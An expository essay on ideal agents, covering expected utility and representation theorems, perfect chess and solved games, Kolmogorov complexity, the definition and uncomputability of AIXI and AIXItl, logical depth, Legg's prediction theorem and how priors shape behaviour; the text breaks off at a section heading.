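# Short definitions of ideal agents and what they tell us about behaviour

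## What is an ideal agent, and what does it mean to specify one?

An ideal agent is a decision maker defined as always making the best choice by some standard, with no limit on computing power. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers all work with ideal agents. The most familiar is the ideal Bayesian decision maker, who assigns a probability to every possibility, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and always takes the action with the best average result. A more recent example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal learning agent. Either definition fits on a few lines, but a reader who understands every symbol may still be unable to say what the agent would do in a given case, so it is fair to ask why anyone models people or machines this way.

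### Expected utility

Decision theorists break a choice down into states, actions and outcomes. A state is a way the world might be that the decision maker cannot control, an action is something she can do, and an outcome is what results from taking that action in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. It will either rain or not, and she will end up wet, dry but encumbered, or dry with her hands free.

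Two sets of numbers go on top of this. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. Each state also gets a probability, and the probabilities she holds before seeing any evidence are her prior. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

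The sum runs over all states *s*, and U(*a*, *s*) is the utility of the outcome that action *a* produces in state *s*. (This simple form assumes that the action has no bearing on which state holds; umbrellas do not bring on rain.) The ideal agent takes the action with the highest total. With the encyclopedia's numbers, the walker faces this:

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
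|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, hands free: 10 |

Taking the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it.

The ranking of the outcomes alone does not settle whether to take the umbrella, because the sizes of the gaps between their utilities also matter. If the utilities are 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for hands free, the ranking is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4 for taking it. The choice of zero and unit makes no difference, since adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves every decision unchanged.

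The walker, with her original utilities, now hears a forecast before she sets out. She knows that the forecaster predicts dry weather before 80% of dry days and, wrongly, before 30% of wet ones. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a state as its prior times the probability of the evidence in that state, divided by the total probability of the evidence. The probability of a dry forecast followed by a dry day is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and the probability of a dry forecast followed by a wet day is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. After hearing a dry forecast, she therefore puts the chance of a dry day at 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 0.64. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6.4, against 5 for taking it, so she leaves it. After a forecast of rain, the same calculation gives a dry day a chance of 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. Leaving the umbrella then has an expected utility of only 1.6, so she takes it.

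Few people could report their utilities if asked. Decision theorists justify using them with representation theorems, which derive the numbers from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best known of these in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets it out, the theorem has four axioms:

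- Completeness (in the sense the word has in preference theory): the agent can rank any two options, ties allowed.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third option, with the same probability, into both A and B does not reverse her ranking of them.

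Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obey these axioms exactly when they rank options by the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The continuity axiom also provides a way to measure utility. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

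Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume that probabilities are known. It treats an act as a function from states to outcomes, so leaving the umbrella at home is the function that pairs rain with getting wet and no rain with free hands. If the agent's preferences over all such functions obey Savage's axioms, they determine a single probability function as well as a utility function. Roughly, someone who would rather bet on rain than on no rain for the same prize must think rain is more likely. The theorem requires preferences over a very large set of acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that leaves the agent wet whether or not it rains.

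Both theorems show that consistent preferences *can be represented* as maximising expected utility. The agent does not have to calculate anything, and she can want anything as long as her preferences are consistent. The economist Peter Hammond complains in *Rationality in Economics* that rationality in normative decision theory has been reduced to "little more than a structural consistency criterion".

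### Specification, policy and behaviour

It is easy to confuse an agent's specification, policy and behaviour. The specification is the rule that determines what the agent does in every situation, whether or not anyone can work out the result. For the walker, it is "maximise expected utility", together with her utilities, her prior and the forecaster's record. The policy lists what the agent does after every possible history of observations. The walker's policy has two entries, which are to leave the umbrella after a forecast of dry weather and to take it after a forecast of rain. The behaviour is what the agent does, step by step, in one particular environment. On a morning when the forecaster predicts rain, the walker takes the umbrella, and the entry for dry weather is not used.

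With an umbrella the distinction looks pedantic, since anyone with a pencil can get from the rule to the table in a minute. It matters much more once the agent acts repeatedly. Take an agent with two possible actions that receives one of two possible observations after each of them. At the first step it has seen nothing, so its policy needs one entry. At the second step it may have seen either observation, which takes two entries, and at the third step four. Each further step doubles the number of histories, so a policy for *m* steps has

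1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵐ⁻¹ = 2ᵐ − 1

entries. (The agent's own past actions need no rows of their own, because the table already determines them.) Each entry records a choice between two actions and so takes one bit. Three steps need 7 bits, ten steps need 1,023, and thirty steps need 1,073,741,823. Over those thirty steps the agent consults just thirty of the billion or so entries, but which thirty depends on what the environment sends it. Meanwhile the rule that fills in the table has not grown: it is still "choose the action with the highest expected utility", with 30 written where 10 stood before.

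Game theorists have long treated choosing each move as it comes up as equivalent to writing down a complete strategy in advance. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, as Hammond recounts, held that a player could just as well give the written strategy to an umpire to carry out. That may be true for the result of the game, but the umpire would need somewhere to store the strategy. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose AI textbook is the subject of the reading notes *Intelligent Agents* (2023), see the field's main challenge as getting rational behaviour "from a smallish program rather than from a vast table". An ideal agent's definition is often a smallish program, but one that would take too long to run.

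### Perfect chess

Chess shows this better than any umbrella. Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from the facts that chess involves no chance after the draw for colours, that both players see everything on the board, and that the rules force every game to end. It follows that in any position either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can be sure of at least a draw. Minimax search determines which:

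- If the game is over, the value of the position is +1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win.
- If White is to move, the value is the highest among the positions White can move to.
- If Black is to move, it is the lowest among the positions Black can move to.

A perfect chess player moves to a position with the best value for its own side. This description, together with the rules of chess and some way of breaking ties, completely specifies the player.

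Applying it means working backwards from the end of every possible game. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves by White and Black, and about 10¹²⁰ variations in a game where each side makes 40 moves. A machine checking a million variations a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He also considered storing the policy as a "dictionary" that lists the right move for every position, and estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions. So nobody knows whether perfect play from the opening position leads to a win or a draw.

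Most experts would bet that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. The Hindustan Times column *Black is OK. White has a problem*, written during the 2026 world championship match, reports that the vast majority of games between chess engines are drawn, as are those between correspondence players with computer help. That is decent evidence, but engines are fallible and could all have missed a forced win.

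Even the parts of perfect play that we can work out are odd, and hard to foresee from the three lines above. Minimax has only three values (win, draw and loss), so a perfect player has no reason to prefer mate in one to a win forty moves away. In a drawn position, it is indifferent between a move that sets its opponent a very hard problem and one that lets him draw without effort, so it might do rather badly at beating human beings. Shannon imagined a game between two players of unlimited intellect. They look at the pieces for a moment, and then one of them resigns or they agree to a draw.

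A rule this short can be enough to work out perfect play. The same three lines define perfect noughts and crosses, where only 5,478 positions can arise and a patient person could write out the whole table (the result is a draw). Some games also have a shortcut. In Nim, players take turns to remove matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. To find a winning move, a player can write the pile sizes in binary, one above the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against perfect play; otherwise she can win by making every count even. From piles of 3, 4 and 5, she does this by taking two matches from the pile of 3. This method needs no search, and Shannon mentions that a machine had already been built that played Nim perfectly. He doubted that chess would ever have such a formula, given how arbitrary and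 complicated its rules are.

Draughts (checkers in North America) lies in between. It has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and no formula like Nim's is known. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Some of their programs worked backwards from the end of the game to compute the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, 39 trillion in all. Others searched forwards from the start, examining around 10¹⁴ positions, until the lines of play reached that database. The team began in 1989, stopped in 1996 because the problem was still too hard, and resumed in 2001, when faster computers took a month to compute databases that had previously taken seven years.

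Even so, the team does not have the full policy. Schaeffer and colleagues call draughts "weakly solved", which means they have a strategy that never loses from the starting position, whichever side it plays. A strong solution would give the result of every position that can arise, and they estimated that storing one would take about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression. Their proof leaves out some of these positions, so if the opponent makes a losing mistake, it may not show how to win. Even less is known about the board game Hex on large boards, where there is a proof that the first player can win but nobody knows how.

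Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions, may since have been solved too. Boing Boing's *Othello solved* (2023) quotes a paper in which Hiroki Takizawa announced a weak solution, showing that the game, like draughts, is a draw with perfect play. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to take a long time to solve, because the number of positions in draughts is only about the square root of the number in chess.

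### How to measure a short rule

So far "short" has meant a few lines of text, but how many lines a definition needs depends on what the reader already knows. Computer scientists use a stricter measure called Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen universal machine. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, like a laptop with unlimited memory. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very low complexity, because a program of a few dozen characters can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because there is hardly any shorter way to produce it than to copy it out.

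The choice of machine determines which programs count as short, but only within limits. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a translating program, so switching machines changes an object's complexity by at most the length of the translator. That difference hardly matters for long objects, but it can matter a good deal for short ones. No program can compute the complexity of every object, but an upper bound is easy to get because the length of any program that produces the object is one.

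Most policies are not simple in this sense. The ten-step agent above has 2¹⁰²³ possible policies, and there are far fewer short programs, so fewer than one policy in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than its table. Policies that follow from a one-line rule are rare exceptions, and perfect chess is an extreme one. The table for perfect chess has something like 10⁴³ entries, but a program of a few pages, containing the rules of the game, minimax and a way to break ties, would print all of them. Its Kolmogorov complexity is therefore tiny, because this measure depends on the program's length and not on how long it takes to run.

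## How short is the definition of AIXI, and why can its actions not be read off it?

A perfect chess player knows the rules of chess. AIXI has to act in an environment whose rules it does not know, so its definition has to cover learning as well as planning, and it still fits on one line. The agent and the environment take turns. In cycle *k* the agent performs an action aₖ, and the environment answers with an observation oₖ and a number rₖ, the reward. After *m* cycles the agent's life is over. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines each action as

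aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ_{q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))

### Reading the line from right to left

At the far right, *q* is a program that describes one way the environment might work. *U* is a universal machine, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the string of observations and rewards that it prints when it runs *q* on the agent's actions. The last sum covers every program whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far and then continues with one particular future. AIXI learns because a program drops out of the sum permanently once its output fails to match what the agent sees. Hutter needs no separate treatment of chance, because a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

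Each remaining program counts for 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024, and every further bit halves the weight. This is the chance of hitting on exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in the 1960s for a simpler problem, predicting a sequence that the predictor cannot influence. The Solomonoff prior gives a string *x* the probability that a universal machine, fed with random bits, prints something that begins with *x*:

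M(x) = Σ_{p : U(p) begins with x} 2^(−ℓ(p))

Solomonoff's prior favours simple strings, because they have short programs, but it doesn't rule out any string that a program could print. It also predicts well in theory. Suppose a computable process generates the data, and a predictor that is given this process makes *E* errors. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a predictor using Solomonoff's prior makes at most *E* errors plus a number that grows with the square root of *E*. AIXI uses the same prior, except that its programs take the agent's actions as input.

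The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating max and Σ are minimax with an average in place of the opponent's move. At each of its turns the agent takes the best action, and at each of the environment's turns it averages over the possible responses, using the weights of the programs that would produce them. The two operations must alternate because the agent will choose its second action after seeing the response to its first. "Arg max" returns the best action rather than its value.

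### Two programs and two cycles

Two programs are enough to illustrate the equation, although a real universal machine runs infinitely many. Suppose the agent has two possible actions, A and B, acts for two cycles, and observes only its reward. Program q₁ is two bits long, so its weight is 1/4, and it gives a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B. Program q₂ is three bits long, so its weight is 1/8, and it gives a reward of 0 for A and 1 for B.

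Whichever action the agent tries first, the reward tells it which program is running, so it will earn 1 in the second cycle in any case. The first action therefore decides only what it earns while finding out:

| First action | Total reward under q₁ (weight 1/4) | Total reward under q₂ (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 |
| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

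The agent's whole policy has three entries. It starts with A, then repeats A if it earns 1 and switches to B if it earns 0.

The weights add up to 3/8, not 1. Dividing by 3/8 would turn them into probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the sums into expected rewards of 1.67 and 1.33. The equation omits this division because it wouldn't change the order of the sums. Like the walker with her umbrella, AIXI is thus an expected utility maximiser. Its utility is reward, and its starting beliefs are Solomonoff's prior.

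### Hutter's argument from simple laws

Hutter sees no reason in advance why ideal rational behaviour should not have a simple description, with most of the traits of intelligence emerging from it. Many people find it absurd that one line could define intelligence, which seems too varied and messy. He replies that simple rules generate complicated results elsewhere. Repeating the step z → z² + c, which squares a number and adds a constant, produces the endlessly detailed pictures known as fractals, and the complexity of chemistry emerges from simple physical laws.

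Some of those traits are explicit in the equation. AIXI plans, because it searches possible futures, and it learns, because it eliminates programs. Other traits would have to emerge. For example, the equation contains no rules of logic, and Hutter thinks it would be very interesting to show that AIXI learns to reason logically because doing so helps it collect reward. He expects AIXI to be highly creative, since creative people are often more successful, but adds that nobody has yet formalised or proved this, or even given an example. He says most of the claims on his list are still unproved.

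The comparison with fractals shows that a one-line definition is not impossible on its face, but it gives no evidence that this particular line has the consequences Hutter hopes for. Fractals also differ from AIXI because a home computer can draw one in seconds by repeating the step, so anyone can see what the rule generates. Chemistry is a closer match, since physicists know the equations but can solve them exactly only for the simplest systems. However, chemists can mix the substances and see what happens, while nobody has an AIXI to observe.

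### What the line leaves open

Hutter also claims that AIXI is complete, in that it is "completely and essentially uniquely defined". He contrasts it with Bayesian statistics, which leaves open the choice of prior, and with the principle of maximising subjective expected utility, which he also regards as incomplete. In the same article he says that the user must first fix a universal machine, a lifetime, and the sets of possible actions and perceptions.

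The choice of universal machine *U* affects which environments AIXI initially considers likely. Hutter allows "any reasonable" machine, but Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a bad choice can drastically affect what AIXI does. To that extent, a definition that leaves *U* unspecified also leaves the choice of prior open.

The lifetime matters because an agent with two cycles left has less reason to experiment than one with two million. Someone also has to choose how to encode the observations. A chess environment could show the position as a list of 64 squares or as a camera image. A program that produces the images has to draw the pieces as well as follow the rules, so it will normally be longer and start with a lower weight.

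The equation also doesn't specify how rewards are assigned. In chess this is easy: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 the rest of the time. Outside games, as Legg (2008) points out in *Machine Super Intelligence*, the universe doesn't define a reward for a particular agent, so someone has to build a system that interprets the state of the world and assigns rewards accordingly. For an imagined robot with AIXI as its brain, Hutter suggests a mixture of battery level, the condition of its body and marks from a teacher. A robot rewarded mostly for its battery level would presumably behave quite differently from one rewarded mostly for its teacher's marks, even though the equation is the same for both.

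Finally, the equation does not settle which action to take when two are exactly equally good. This gap affects whether anyone can work out AIXI's actions, even though it looks like the most trivial one.

### Why no program computes AIXI

Even if someone supplies all of this, the last sum still covers infinitely many programs, and some of them may run forever without printing anything. Adding just one such program to the toy case causes trouble. Call it q₃, and assume for the sake of argument that it is only two bits long. It begins by searching for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. If q₃ finds one, it stops searching and gives a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A. If there is none, it prints nothing and contributes nothing to the sum.

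If the conjecture is true, the earlier calculation stands and the agent starts with A. If it is false, q₃ counts toward B, as q₂ does. Starting with A is then worth 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875 and starting with B is worth 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, so the agent starts with B. Working out its first move therefore requires settling Goldbach's conjecture. AIXI's sum includes programs that run every kind of search, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop.

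This makes it plausible that no program can compute AIXI, and Leike and Hutter prove it for every universal machine. They assume that some program computes AIXI's actions. One could then easily write an environment that runs this program alongside the agent. The environment gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and gives the maximum reward in every cycle after the agent first does something else. Because this environment is itself a program, AIXI assigns it some weight *w* greater than zero. As AIXI keeps receiving no reward, the value it expects from continuing eventually falls below *w*, on a scale where 1 is the most it could receive. Departing would be worth at least *w*, because the environment with that weight would give the maximum reward from then on. AIXI would therefore depart, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

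AIXI's policy is computable, however, for any single fixed lifetime. With two actions, two possible responses and thirty cycles, the policy is a finite table of about a billion entries, and some program prints that table, if only by copying it out. Leike and Hutter rule out a program that takes any lifetime and prints the right table for it. The table for thirty cycles exists, but the definition provides no procedure for picking it out from the other 2^1,073,741,823 − 1 candidates.

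The definition of perfect chess is also a program that would eventually print a table of perfect moves. AIXI's definition is only one line long, but it is not a program. If AIXI has an infinite lifetime, no program can print its policy, so the policy's Kolmogorov complexity is infinite by the usual convention.

### Getting close without knowing it

A program that cannot compute an answer may still be able to converge on it. In the Goldbach example, a program could output "A" while it searches for a counterexample, then switch permanently to "B" if it finds one. It ends up with the right answer either way, but while the output is still "A", nobody can tell whether it will change.

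A function *f* is limit-computable if some program φ(x, k) gives answers that approach f(x) as *k*, the time allowed, increases. Leike and Hutter compare φ to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment to get a provisional answer. The answer will be close to f(x) if the program has run long enough, but there is no way to know whether it has. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, since otherwise ordinary computers could not approximate it and it would be useless as a guide to practical research.

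Hutter wrote in a 2012 article that AIXI's actions are limit-computable. Three years later, he and Leike found that this does not follow, because two actions can have exactly the same value. A program can compute ever closer approximations of both values. If one value is higher, its approximation will eventually move ahead and stay there. If the values are equal, the approximations may keep overtaking each other forever, and the program's provisional choice may never settle. Either action would then be as good as the other, but establishing that the values are equal is harder than finding the higher of two unequal values.

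The remedy is to accept an action whose value is within some small margin ε of the best. Leike and Hutter show that with a finite lifetime this "ε-optimal" version of AIXI is limit-computable. They place the exact version at most one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how far they lie beyond the reach of ordinary programs. (For a finite lifetime they prove only that exact AIXI is not computable, which leaves open whether some way of breaking ties would make it limit-computable.)

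The definition itself caused a further problem for agents with an infinite lifetime. In his 2005 book, Hutter defined the value of a policy in a way that ignores rewards from any future in which the environment eventually stops. Although the definition is short, this consequence came to light only ten years later, when Hutter and Leike published it. In their example, A gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while B gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever without giving any more. An agent that maximises expected reward takes A, but the 2005 definition selects B. On some universal machines, even the ε-optimal version of the agent defined in 2005 is not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter solved both problems by using a different formula for value that counts every reward the agent receives.

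### AIXItl

Hutter saw from the start that AIXI was not computable, and designed a version that is. It is called AIXItl, after the limits *t* on time and *l* on length, and he describes how it works in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*. The aim is to do at least as well as any rival agent whose program has at most *l* bits and takes at most *t* steps of computation per cycle:

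- Each rival program has to print a rating along with every action, estimating how much reward it will go on to earn.
- Before its first action, AIXItl goes through all possible proofs up to a certain length. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overrate themselves.
- It discards the programs that are longer than *l* bits, and cuts off any that takes more than *t* steps in a cycle.
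- In each cycle it runs all the programs that are left and performs the action that comes with the highest rating.

Without the proofs, AIXItl could give control to a useless program that printed enormous ratings. With them, it can rely on the highest rating. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes the resulting agent as superior to any other with the same limits on time and length. The original guarantee is a little narrower, since it covers only agents with a short enough proof that they do not overrate themselves, and so leaves out even a very good agent if no such proof exists.

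AIXItl takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle, after a setup time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an agent that matched all its rivals without using more time than they do would be the most intelligent algorithm possible for that amount of time, but one can realistically hope only for an agent that needs a constant multiple of *t*. For AIXItl the constant is 2^l. If the rivals are 400 bits long, the length of fifty characters of text, this is about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰, more than Shannon's estimate of the number of variations in a game of chess. The version in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* limits the environments instead of the rivals, but it has the same factor. Legg concludes that AIXItl is technically computable but would need "impossibly vast" resources.

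### Planning and inference are hard on their own

The factor of 2^l comes from considering every program up to a certain length. An agent given a single known environment would avoid that factor, but it would still have to plan. Legg notes that the time AIXI's search takes grows exponentially with how far it looks ahead. With two actions and two possible responses, each cycle multiplies the number of futures by four, so thirty cycles give about 10¹⁸ of them.

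Cleverer methods avoid this explosion when the agent can always see the full state of its environment, as a backgammon player can. Planning time then grows only as a power of the number of states. Planning is far harder when the agent sees only clues to the state, as a poker player or a doctor does. Leike's thesis collects the main results. Mundhenk and colleagues proved in 2000 that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether any policy achieves more than a given expected reward. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists generally believe that they can take exponential time. Sabbadin and colleagues showed in 2007 that the problem is just as hard if the agent's actions only gather information and never change the hidden state. Madani and colleagues proved that planning is undecidable when there is no limit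 on how long the agent acts, which means that no program can solve every case, however long it runs.

The ideal Bayesian must also update probabilities, which took one line of arithmetic for the walker and her weather forecast. Updating is much harder with many interdependent variables, such as a few hundred diseases and symptoms. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks, the standard way to represent such dependencies, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network, and most experts believe none exists. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing even a good approximation is NP-hard in general.

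These results all concern the worst case, and many particular problems are easy. But they apply to agents that know far more about their environment than AIXI does, so computing an ideal agent's behaviour can be infeasible even when everything in its definition is computable.

### Logical depth

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure any of this, because it ignores running time. In the 1980s, the physicist and computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure that includes running time, called logical depth. The logical depth of an object is roughly the time it takes to produce the object from its shortest description. More exactly, it is the shortest running time among all programs that print the object and are at most *s* bits longer than the shortest such program. The allowance of *s* bits keeps the depth from depending on one very slow program when a slightly longer one would be much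 faster.

A million alternating zeros and ones are shallow, and so is a record of a million coin tosses, because printing a simple pattern and copying out a record are both quick. Deep objects lie between these extremes. They have short descriptions, but computing the object from any short description takes a long time.

The table of perfect play in Nim is large but shallow for its size, because the trick with binary columns fills in each entry almost immediately. The table for perfect chess is probably very deep, since minimax would take so long to fill it in, although a formula like Nim's would show that it is shallow. A policy for AIXItl with high limits on time and program length is probably deep for the same reason. Each specification fully determines the policy, and depth measures how much computation it takes to get from one to the other. If an object is deep, no short trick can avoid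 that computation, because the trick would itself be a short, fast program for the object.

### Legg's theorem

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* contains a theorem that seems to rule out a computable agent that is nearly as short as AIXI's definition and nearly as general.

A predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, and it may use as much time, memory and data as it needs. Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every computable sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*.

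The proof uses the same method as the environment that rewards AIXI for departing from its policy. For any predictor, we can write a program that runs it, prints the opposite of its guess, and repeats this forever. The predictor gets every bit of the resulting sequence wrong. Yet the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because its program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. So every simple predictor fails completely on some simple sequence, and a predictor that learns all sequences up to complexity *n* cannot have complexity much below *n*.

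A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, but not all sequences up to a high level of complexity. For example, one that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that starts with a billion random bits and then continues with zeros for ever. Legg also shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. It stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that go on printing for ever. In each round it runs all programs of up to *n* bits until the stored number of them have printed enough bits, and ignores the rest. This number takes about *n* bits to write down, and no general method can compute it.

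AIXItl looks like a counterexample. Only the digits that specify its limits change in its program when the limits change. The number 1,000 can be written in ten bits, yet AIXItl with *l* set to 1,000 is supposed to match rival programs of up to 1,000 bits.

The time limit removes the contradiction. Legg's theorem covers all computable sequences up to a given complexity, including those that take extremely long to compute, and these slow sequences force a predictor to be complex. He proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose *n*th bit some program can produce within 2^n steps. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts with the first one that fits. The proof also works with a much looser limit, such as 2^(2^n). Legg does not apply this result to AIXItl, but the same reasoning holds, because AIXItl only has to match rivals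 that take at most *t* steps per cycle. An environment that always did the opposite of what AIXItl predicted would have a short program, but it would have to run AIXItl, which takes about 2^l × t steps per cycle. A rival limited to *t* steps could not keep up with this environment by running AIXItl too.

The theorem applies again if running time counts towards complexity. Legg points out that it holds for any such measure, as long as flipping a single bit adds little complexity. Leonid Levin's measure, for example, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A rival that is 1,000 bits long and takes a billion steps per cycle scores about 1,000 + 30 on this measure. AIXItl is shorter but takes about 2^1,000 times as many steps, so its running time alone adds about 1,000 + 30 to the length of its program.

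In his thesis, Legg says that the theorem "puts an end to our hope" of an extremely general and yet relatively simple prediction algorithm. That is true if "extremely general" includes sequences that he says are practically impossible to compute. An agent is unlikely to need to predict those, and a short program is enough in principle for the rest. But the short programs proved to be general, AIXItl and Legg's own predictor, work by trying every possibility, and neither theorem provides a faster one. Legg thought the way forward was to limit the resources of the predictors as well as the sequences, but warned that this would make the analysis much more difficult.

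The programs inspired by AIXI that run on real computers lack its generality. One that Legg describes played games with two moves for each player and looked eight cycles ahead. Hutter reports that a later one, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. It replaces the sum over all programs with a method borrowed from data compression, and samples possible futures instead of working through them all. Both programs combine weighted prediction with looking ahead, as AIXI does, but they consider far fewer environments, so Hutter's results about AIXI do not necessarily apply to them.

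## How much of an ideal agent's behaviour is decided by its prior?

Two walkers have the same utilities and trust the same forecaster, but one initially gives rain a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.9. Both hear a forecast of dry weather. The first now gives a dry day a probability of 0.64 and leaves her umbrella at home, as before. The second gives it 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27) = 0.23, so leaving the umbrella is worth 2.3 to her and taking it is worth 5, and she takes it. Both are ideal Bayesians, because the theory specifies how to revise a prior but not which prior to start with. AIXI's definition specifies Solomonoff's prior, but that prior depends on which universal machine someone chooses.

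### When opinions merge

Evidence will not always bring people together, though Bayesians often reply that it will, wherever they start. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Ann gives a probability of 1/2 to this bias and 1/2 to the coin being fair, while Bob gives them 1/100 and 99/100. Before the first toss, Ann puts the chance of heads at 0.6 and Bob at 0.502. Getting 70 heads in 100 tosses is about 3,700 times more probable with the biased coin than with the fair one, so after that result Ann puts the chance at 0.70 and Bob at 0.695. Cara, who was certain that the coin was fair, still puts it at 0.5 and always will, because she gave the bias a probability of zero.

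David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* states it using Q for the true probabilities of the sequence and P for an observer's. If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q, then the observer's predictions of the entire future almost surely approach the true ones. For two observers, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) describes the condition as agreement on which events are possible. These events include facts about the whole infinite sequence, such as the share of heads settling at 0.7. Cara gives that event probability zero, so the theorem does not apply to her.

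The condition is demanding if taken literally. Someone who spreads her prior evenly over every bias from 0 to 1 also gives probability zero to a share of exactly 0.7. Yet after the same 100 tosses she puts the chance of another head at 71/102, or 0.696. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that predictions of the near future can converge without absolute continuity if the prior is spread around the truth. Some restriction on priors is still necessary. Miller and Sanchirico conclude in *Genericity of Nowhere Weak Merging* that Bayesian updating on infinite sequences is vacuous by itself, and that theorists have to add substantive assumptions about what people believe.

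AIXI's prior meets Blackwell and Dubins's condition in every computable environment. It gives the true environment some weight *w* above zero, so the prior probability of any event is at least *w* times its true probability. But the theorem gives no bound on how long predictions take to converge, and it applies to observers whose beliefs don't affect the sequence they observe.

### Changing the machine costs a predictor little

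Changing the universal machine alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most *c* bits, where *c* is the length of the longer of the two programs that translate between the machines. This result, called the invariance theorem, also limits how much an odd machine can harm a predictor.

A predictor that always guesses the bit to which Solomonoff's prior gives more weight makes at most *K* errors on a sequence whose shortest program has *K* bits, however long the sequence. Each time the guess is wrong, the new bit eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at no more than 1 and can never fall below 2^(−K), the weight of the shortest program, so it can halve at most *K* times. If the predictor uses the other machine, it makes at most *K* + *c* errors.

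If *c* is 1,000, the extra errors hardly matter over a billion bits, but the bound is useless over the first 500, since nobody can make more than 500 errors in 500 guesses. Theorists mostly care about the long run. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), they treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every choice.

Real predictors can be more sensitive to the choice of machine than the ideal one. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers predictors trained to imitate the ideal one. Their guarantees are averages over environments, weighted according to one particular machine. Switching to a different machine keeps the form of the guarantee but can increase an environment's weight by a factor of up to 4^c, where c is the length in bits of the translator between the machines. For a 100-bit translator, this factor is about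 10⁶⁰.

### A belief that protects itself

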